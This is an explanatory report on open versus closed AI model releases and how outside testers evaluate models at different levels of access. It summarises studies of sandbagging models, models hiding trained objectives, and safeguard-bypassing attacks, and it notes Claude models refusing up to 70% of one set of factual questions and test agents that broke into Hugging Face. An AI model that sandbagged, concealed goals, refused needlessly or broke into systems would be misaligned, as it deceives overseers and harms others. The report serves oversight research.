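# Open and closed AI development: effects on safety testing and shared evaluation methods

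## What can be open or closed: models, data, code and tests

In open artificial intelligence (AI) development, the developer publishes a trained model for anyone to download, sometimes with the data and software used to make it. In closed development, the model stays on the developer's computers, and everyone else uses it through a website or a programming interface. People who test AI models for safety can also publish their test questions and scoring software or keep them private. Both choices affect how much outsiders can learn about a model and whether others can check their findings.

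### What a release can contain

A language model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights using a huge number of examples, so they hold what the model has learned. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can alter the model or run it on their own machine without showing the developer their data, according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This takes far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch.

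A model that is free to download may still be of little use to a small university group because of the hardware it needs. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. These cost about $200,000 in total, not including servers.

Training data are the text, images and other examples a model learns from. Developers assemble them in stages, starting with a vast general collection for "pretraining" and then adding smaller sets that teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Outsiders who have the data can search it for a particular document, private information or test questions. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, which is less useful than the data itself because the pages can change or disappear, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point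 out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026).

Training code covers the programs that filter the data and train the model, together with their settings. Outsiders can use it to see how the developer prepared the data, and a well-equipped group can use it to repeat or vary parts of the process. Few groups can afford to repeat all of it, and running the same code on the same data will not normally produce exactly the same weights.

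Documentation is the easiest thing to publish, usually as a technical report and a "model card", a short account of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. It lets outsiders read a developer's statements about a model but not test the model itself. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining. Open-weight releases met about five of the 24 on average. Releases that also opened their data and code met about 16, partly because some of the requirements concern that data and code. Developers do not steadily improve their documentation. Meta's Llama models met ten requirements, then six, then eight over three releases. A reader who relies on an old report to understand a new model may therefore be misled.

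The last category, evaluation materials, consists of the test tasks, expected answers, scoring software and the model's raw outputs. An outsider who has them can rerun a test to check the developer's score, or run the same test on a different model.

### From closed to fully open

Developers can publish any mixture of models, data, code and tests, so openness is a scale. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series are at one end, and their weights stay with the developer. The developer's interface may still let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, or return the scores the model assigned to each possible next word. NTIA describes another arrangement, in which a developer gives the weights only to vetted researchers.

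An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the prime example of a model in between, since Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it. Instella-MoE, a fairly small model, is close to fully open. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), its developers released the weights from each major stage of training, along with the data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols.

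The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

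The definition requires developers to share whatever data they lawfully can, but not all of it, and this is its most disputed point. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and laws that allow training on a text often forbid sharing it. Zingg and colleagues think the definition is too loose, and count data as open only if the developer publishes all or most of it. The Open Source Initiative has a fair case where the aim is to let people modify a system. The stricter meaning is more useful for safety testing, because nobody can check data for leaked test questions if the developer has only described it.

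The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, backs a scheme that grades models. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that are often both called "open". Completeness is how many parts of the work the developer has released. Openness is whether the licences allow free use of those parts. Anyone can download the weights of the language model BLOOM, for instance, but it fails on openness because its licence restricts what users may do with it.

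LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) sorts 17 components into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights, documentation and test results. The middle class adds the training code and the code and data for evaluation, and the top class adds the training data and the weights from intermediate stages of training. Even in the lowest class, a developer that reports results on its own test must publish that test in full. A model with freely licensed weights, good documentation and no training code could reach the framework's lowest class but fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

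By either standard, most models that their developers advertise as "open source" are only open-weight. Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative tested existing models against its definition. Pythia and OLMo, two research models from non-profits, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

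White and colleagues attribute this partly to confusion, since developers attach software licences to things that are not software, and partly to "openwashing", the loose use of "open" as a selling point. Developers also have incentives to withhold data. Copyright owners can search a published dataset for their own work, and owners of high-quality private data rarely agree to its publication.

### Who releases what in late 2026

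The leading American developers keep their best models closed. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was a few months behind by Raschka's measure. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the top American open-weight model. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

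Fully open releases continue too, mostly from other kinds of organisation. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 came out in October. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), lists freely licensed weights, training code and evaluation code, with every training dataset publicly available.

RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, tracks 96 models. By the rough count in its *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, 51% of them are open in some form. With rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models in 2026 came from China. Companies also change their approach from one model to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and published it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed, and then released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama series to the closed Muse Spark.

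### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can open a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after months, but it cannot close a model whose weights people have already downloaded, such as Meta's Llama. Those people can copy the weights and pass them on, and deleting the original file from a public site does not remove the copies. Mistral distributed Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

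Licences do little to control how released models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. NTIA notes, however, that the largest models usually run in commercial data centres, so a legal demand to take one down is more likely to work than a demand to take down a small model on someone's laptop.

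If a tester finds a serious flaw in a closed model, the developer can change or withdraw the model for every user at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. They conclude that developers should set the warning levels in their pre-release tests more conservatively for open-weight models. That seems right, because pre-release testing is the last chance to find a flaw and stop the release.

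### The parts and kinds of a safety evaluation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks. The tester first needs a task set, here a collection of practice networks with a goal for each. The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. An evaluation harness is the software that gives the model the tasks, runs its actions, and scores and logs the results. The harness includes a scorer, which determines what counts as success. A program might check whether the model retrieved a hidden file, while a person or a second model might grade vaguer tasks. Finally, the tester writes a report. Each part can be public or private independently of the others, so a tester might publish the harness but keep the tasks private.

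The prompts and software used in a test can change its result considerably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined safety scores when a model works inside a scaffold, software that splits a job into steps and passes them to the model. Scores from direct use of the model did not carry over to scaffolded use, and the format of the questions alone changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. A score reported without its prompts and software is therefore hard to interpret and even harder to repeat.

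Safety evaluations come in three main kinds:

- Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. In Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, issued by an industry body, the strongest version takes place before the developer adds safeguards, and testers may use every available tool, fine-tuning included.
- Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do. The question might be whether it breaks into a system unasked while carrying out some ordinary job.
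- Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections against misuse hold. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusals. Others sit around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans.

The kinds of tests overlap in practice. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, gives the example of a coding test that happens to reveal how honest a model is. CeSIA also describes capability results as upper bounds on the potential risk. That holds only if testers tried thoroughly to draw out the model's abilities. Otherwise, the score is below what a determined misuser could reach.

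The tests someone can run on a model depend on their access to it. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a view of some internals or permission to fine-tune, and white-box access includes the full weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Published weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware to run the model. The developer of a closed model can still grant this access privately to chosen testers, so closed models can also be tested in depth.

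### Is the model open, and is the test open?

A model and the tests used to evaluate it can each be open or closed, and all four combinations occur. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a study of methods for improving AI-written code, tested the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on HumanEval+, a public set of programming problems. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, used both public benchmarks and private ones of its own to compare open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with closed American models.

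| | Open test | Closed test |
|---|---|---|
| **Open model** | Apertus 1.5, with the evaluation code its developers published | DeepSeek V3.1 on CAISI's private benchmarks |
| **Closed model** | Claude Opus 5.5 on HumanEval+ | OpenAI's GPT-5 on CAISI's private benchmarks |

The main reason to keep a test private is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination inflates the score because the model may have memorised answers it was meant to work out. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so any test published there could end up in it. Documentation rarely shows whether this has happened. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined, including the fully open ones, met the requirement on reporting overlap between training data and tests. If a model is fully open, however, outsiders can search its training data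 for test material themselves.

Scores alone seldom prove contamination. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, two models already solved about 96% of HumanEval+, and techniques meant to improve their code tended to lower that score. The losses did not appear on programming contests held after the models' training had ended. Memorised answers would explain this, but so would the high starting score, which left little room for improvement and much more for decline. The author calls the benchmark "likely contaminated" and leaves the cause of the losses open.

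A held-out test set, whose items the tester keeps from the public, avoids this problem. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that uses test data the models have not seen in advance, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes. A tester can publish a private test later but, as with weights, cannot undo the release, because once the questions are on the web, the developer of any later model may collect them with other web data.

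## What a tester can find out at each level of access to a model

At the start of 2024, outside testers of the leading closed models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little access to support strong claims about safety. It noted that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure, whereas a tester who sees a model's inner workings can search for failures more efficiently and may find evidence that some are absent. A tester who can fine-tune the model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Part of the paper's evidence came from image-recognition systems, and it acknowledged that some of the same techniques are harder to use on text.

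Researchers have since compared levels of access directly, often on language models. Their results support the argument for letting testers fine-tune a model better than the argument for letting them inspect its internals. The table lists the tests that each kind of access adds, drawing on the techniques that Casper and colleagues describe and on a later classification in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

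| What the tester gets | Tests this adds |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sets of questions; prompts that try to provoke a failure |
| Visible reasoning | Checks on why a model failed or refused a task |
| Word probabilities | Direct estimates of how likely a given answer is; prompt searches that use these estimates |
| Fine-tuning | Attempts to restore abilities that earlier training suppressed |
| Internal activity | Detectors for lies and other hidden behaviour; changes to the activity while the model runs |
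| Full weights | All of these without the developer's help; exact repetition; comparison of two versions |

### Outputs only

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can give it a fixed set of questions, write prompts to provoke a failure, or have another model write thousands of such prompts. The tester can also develop an attack on an open-weight model, where every internal detail is available, and then try it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

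*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also notes that the same method works on any kind of model and that the results show how the system would behave in practice.

Output tests can work very well on a simple model with common flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight small models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. In some copies, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of those that a program could check, 60% failed, although most of the failed reports described real irregularities that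 were too small to count. Seeing the weights of two of the models barely changed how accurately Astra described them. But these models had only 25 inputs, and each planted subgroup error affected 6% to 13% of patients, so a few dozen random queries would normally include an affected patient.

Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 queries on average, and a tester draws queries at random from the kind that users send. If p is the chance of failure on one query, the chance that n independent queries all pass is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. After 10,000 queries the chance is still 37%, and the tester needs about 30,000 to bring it down to 5%. A service that handles a million such queries a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers in that time.

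The same formula gives the failure rates a tester can rule out after seeing no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate in the example.

Even this calculation is optimistic about misuse, because it assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the scorer recognises every failure. A model might fail only when a prompt contains one particular phrase. Random queries will almost never include that phrase, but someone who knows it can cause the failure every time. A tester cannot try every prompt either. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or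 pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than any a tester finds through prompts.

Testers can get more out of each query by estimating probabilities instead of counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that each query would produce an unwanted behaviour, and found that the highest probability they observed grew predictably with the number of queries. They used this trend to forecast which behaviours would emerge with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates a different approach, which is to sample from the model in a way that produces a chosen behaviour more often. Both approaches require the tester to specify the behaviour in advance, so they are of little use for finding failures that nobody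 has thought of.

### Visible reasoning and word probabilities

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues classify this text as part of black-box access because it is output, but outside testers only sometimes get to see it. The reasoning is most useful when a model does badly. For instance, a model that fails to break into a practice network may lack the skill, have refused the task, or be performing below its ability. The final answer can look the same in all three cases, but the reasoning may show which one applies.

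However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful in this sense. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies deception that does not appear in a model's words at all, using detectors that read its internal activity. A tester who finds nothing suspicious in the written reasoning therefore has some evidence that the model is safe, but not enough to conclude that it is.

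Token probabilities solve part of the sampling problem. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and software picks one. If the interface returns these probabilities, a tester can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying those of its tokens. A single query is then enough to detect a one-token answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Without the probabilities, a tester would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

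Word probabilities also help testers find prompts that cause failures. If rewording a prompt makes a harmful answer slightly more likely, the tester can keep making similar changes even though the model still refuses. A tester who sees only the outputs would get a refusal both times and couldn't tell that the rewording had made a difference.

This works well only for answers that the tester can write down exactly. A dangerous reply could take too many forms for the tester to add up all their probabilities. If the model reasons first, the probability of its answer also depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. The tester also still has to choose the prompt. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design, such as its internal dimensions.

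### Fine-tuning

A tester who can fine-tune a model can check whether it lacks an ability or just didn't show it in a test. The tester trains the model a little and repeats the test. If the score jumps, the model probably had the ability before the training.

Che and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind on one small language model, Llama 3 8B. To suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, they used eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that used prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

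The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After unlearning, the best version from each of eight methods scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest prompt attack on each version raised the score to between 27% and 39%, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The strongest attack on the model itself raised the score to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight versions. The eighth reached only 36%, but it had trouble producing fluent text.

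In most cases, a single training update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. That seems far too little training to teach the subject, so the fine-tuning probably revealed knowledge the model already had. The comparison also gives prompt testing an advantage, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would affect the output), which a black-box tester cannot compute.

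These results matter even for closed models whose users can only send prompts. New prompt attacks keep appearing, and a tester cannot try those that don't exist yet. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 model versions they tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, supplied further prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. This is less certain for much larger models, since every version tested came from the same 8-billion-weight model.

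Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in which one team prepared five models for another team to investigate. Two models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

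The investigators began with 160 working hours in which they could read transcripts, try prompts and use detectors on the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

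Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved the harmless models, so a higher score did not show that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because the higher score is the relevant one either way.

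The method needs correct answers to the same kind of task. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on tasks where they were not sandbagging, the hidden ability did not come back. For the most dangerous tasks, where hidden ability would matter most, testers may have no correct answers to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one whose sandbagging arose on its own during training.

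### Internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Testers can train a small classifier, or "probe", to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as one that accompanies false statements. Other tools break the numbers down into features that a person can label, such as "government regulation". Testers can also change the numbers while the model runs and see how its output changes.

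Casper and colleagues gave an example of what access to a model's internal activity could add. Suppose a tester suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please liberal or conservative users. With outputs alone, the tester can only collect answers and look for signs of this. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers in this way. This is hard to show, because a classifier may fail even when the information is present, if it is too simple or was trained on too few examples.

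An auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gave early support to the case for deeper access. Four teams investigated a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that could use the model only through an interface did not. But access to the weights came together with access to the training data, so it is unclear which made the difference. Four teams are also too few to settle the question.

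Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of access from the effects of other resources. They trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit and varied how much of the model each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which they used as a proxy for the auditor's computing power.

In the fairness audit, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to more of the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on predictions that run from 0 to 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. This is expected because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can estimate by collecting enough outputs, without knowing how the model produced them.

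Access mattered much more where the developer might be cheating. In this audit, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different one. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. On average, adding the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, which is better than guessing but would still produce many wrong accusations.

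The fairness and manipulation audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one internal layer, the one nearest the output, improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data made up for some of the missing access. Probes with no internal access scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, while probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000.

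Those probes were trained on cases in which the model was told to lie. They did far worse on other kinds of lies, such as falsely denying knowledge of a subject to a user who states a harmful purpose. The average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was an answer the model picked only under pressure, probes did best with word probabilities, and access to internal layers made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that probes with more information may fit too closely to the lies in their training examples. That would be a serious problem, because a tester looking for a new kind of deception will rarely have examples of it to train on.

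Sheshadri and colleagues compared a wider range of tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about what its hidden behaviour was.

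With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied texts, which the tested model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed internal activity did less well. On the group of models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

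One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the investigator found this bias in only one of 16 runs by chatting. When it used a tool that breaks internal activity into features, the tool brought up topics such as AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about them, and it found the bias in eight runs. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15.

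Sheshadri and colleagues traced the disappointing results partly to how the investigator used its tools. Some internal tools produced so much irrelevant material that the investigator followed false leads. In other cases, it had a useful clue but did not work out what the clue meant. For example, when one tool picked out features about the format of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, the investigator asked only general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might do better with the same information.

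Several of the successful black-box tools require the tester to control the exact text that the model continues, including the start of the model's reply. An ordinary chat window does not allow this, so a tester who has only the public version of a closed chatbot may be unable to use them.

Internal access has helped in other experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), information from inside a model helped an auditor discover facts that the model had learned to conceal. Information taken in the same way from the original, unaltered model did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the benefit came from the hidden knowledge. However, one of the test models was unrealistically easy to read because of how its developers had trained it. *Telling FIBS* reports that in earlier comparisons, probes matched or beat text-only monitors on several tasks, but internal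 access brought no improvement in other studies.

Casper and colleagues were right that outputs alone are insufficient for some audits. Yes-or-no predictions did not expose the substituted responses, however many were collected, and prompting recovered little of the knowledge that fine-tuning brought back. Their broader recommendation, that auditors should have deeper access whenever the public wants closer scrutiny, needs more qualification now than it did in 2024, because deeper access hardly helped with fairness and sometimes made an investigator or a lie detector worse. Their call for auditors to disclose what access they had looks even stronger now. In the lie-detection study, probes that read only the replies scored 0.78 on one language model and 0.91 on another, so even the same access can produce audits of quite different quality.

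### Full weights

Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement for white-box tests in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers but runs whatever procedures the tester requests. In principle, this allows every test described so far. The main advantage of holding a copy of the weights is independence from the developer, because the tester can run as many queries as the available hardware allows and need not worry that the developer has substituted one response for another.

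A tester's own copy of a model also stays the same, whereas the developer of a closed model may update it without notice or withdraw it, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an earlier test. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a hypothetical incident to show why this matters. An AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator with black-box access can save the conversations and note the model's version, but has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour. The firm can also examine its own logs, instructions and databases. Comparing the model before and after an update requires the weights, and tracing the fault to corrupted training examples would also require the training data.

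Researchers already make heavy use of this freedom. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined about 550 papers that mentioned well-known open-weight models and found that 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. In the 137 papers they examined that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. A few fine-tuned closed models through an interface, but the developer's settings limited what they could change or observe.

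| Use that required weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further general training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. They cover only research that needed weights, since Miller and colleagues left out papers that just sent prompts to open-weight models. Much of the work was unrelated to safety, such as teaching models Chinese vocabulary or chemistry, or making them run on cheaper machines.

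Some papers show what safety researchers can do with access to a model's weights. One group changed individual layers of a model and found that even small edits could make it respond badly to questions about subjects such as biotechnology. Another used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Some images bypassed the model's safeguards, and others extracted information from the text it was processing.

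A tester with a model's full weights can still try only a small sample of the possible prompts, although gradients and fine-tuning offer better ways to search. Nobody can yet work out everything a large model will do by reading its weights. The weights also don't include any filters, hidden instructions or tools that the developer has added around the model in the finished product, so the tester has to test the product itself to find out how often it fails.

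## How outsiders get to test closed models

Anyone with an account can test a closed model in its finished form. An outsider needs the developer's permission to test it before release or without its safeguards, and that permission usually comes with conditions. The developer may choose the tester, limit the time and the questions, and require a say in what the tester publishes.

| Route | Who takes part | What the tester can use | What reaches the public |
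|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Anyone | The released product | Whatever the tester publishes |
| Researcher programme | Applicants the developer accepts | Mostly released models, free or at a discount | Usually the researcher's own paper |
| Bug bounty | Often vetted applicants | A product or safeguard to attack | What the bounty's rules allow |
| Commissioned test | Organisations the developer invites | Often an early version, sometimes without safeguards | The developer's summary, and sometimes a report it has approved |
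| Test by a rival | Another developer | In 2025, released models with some safeguards relaxed | Reports from both companies |
| Embedded assessment | Staff of chosen organisations | Agreed material at the developer's offices | Reports under negotiated rules |

### Accounts, research credits and bounties

A tester with a paid account needs no invitation and can publish without the developer's permission, but the account gives access only to the product. As Charnock and colleagues note, a product's safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is, and rate limits may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. The tests also come too late to influence the decision to release the model. Customers must accept the developer's terms of service, and the developer may suspend a tester's account because sending hundreds of prompts about weapons to see which ones a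 model refuses looks much like misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give selected researchers free use of their models. These programmes help academics with small budgets, but they mostly fund tests that a richer customer could already run.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find a particular kind of flaw. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT Agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Bounties can attract skilled attackers who don't work for any testing organisation. A successful attack clearly proves there is a flaw, but an unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because outsiders rarely know how many people tried or how hard.

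### A commissioned test, from invitation to publication

Developers also invite specialist organisations to test models, often before release. Government institutes such as UK AISI do this under their own agreements. Other testers include METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that each arrangement normally has its own contract, whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI, however, published extracts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

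OpenAI chooses the organisations and uses them in three ways. Some evaluate a model with their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Others review OpenAI's methods instead of running tests, which OpenAI considers more practical when an experiment needs equipment that few outsiders have. OpenAI also asks experts to try a model on tasks from their field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel made up its own biology scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice.

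By default, testers get a model that OpenAI intends to release. If a test requires more, they may get an early version, the model's raw reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. OpenAI may also show them selected results from its own tests. It can agree not to store their prompts, to keep private test questions confidential.

The time available varies widely. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, whereas Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In less than a week, testers can run a test they already have, but they may not have time to find the cause of odd results, fix the software and run the test again.

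Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under one clause in the extracts, the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model are confidential, and so is anything the tester discovers by using it. The clause applies to each version of a model separately and depends on whether OpenAI has released that version by the time the tester wants to publish. Read literally, it keeps results from an early version confidential even if OpenAI later releases a slightly different one. The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing any research from the work.

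Other extracts make the contract's own terms confidential but also limit the duty of confidentiality. In one, the duty lasts two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover disclosures required by law or non-commercial research on a publicly available version of the model. Otherwise, a tester who finds something alarming in an unreleased model can tell OpenAI but may need its permission to tell anyone else.

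OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, but testers who hope to be invited back still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI usually summarises the results in the system card it publishes with the model. Testers can also publish their own reports once OpenAI has checked them for confidential information and factual errors, as METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have done. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

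### Developers testing each other's models

A rival developer already has the skill and equipment for a thorough test, and does not depend on the other company for income. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

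Both companies therefore published unflattering facts about each other's models, and customers could use this information. But the models were already on sale, and an exchange like this happens only if both companies want it. It is also unlikely to lead to deeper access, because developers have the most reason to hide their weights and training methods from rivals.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

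In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then allowed outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that investigation in enough detail to show how access affected the findings.

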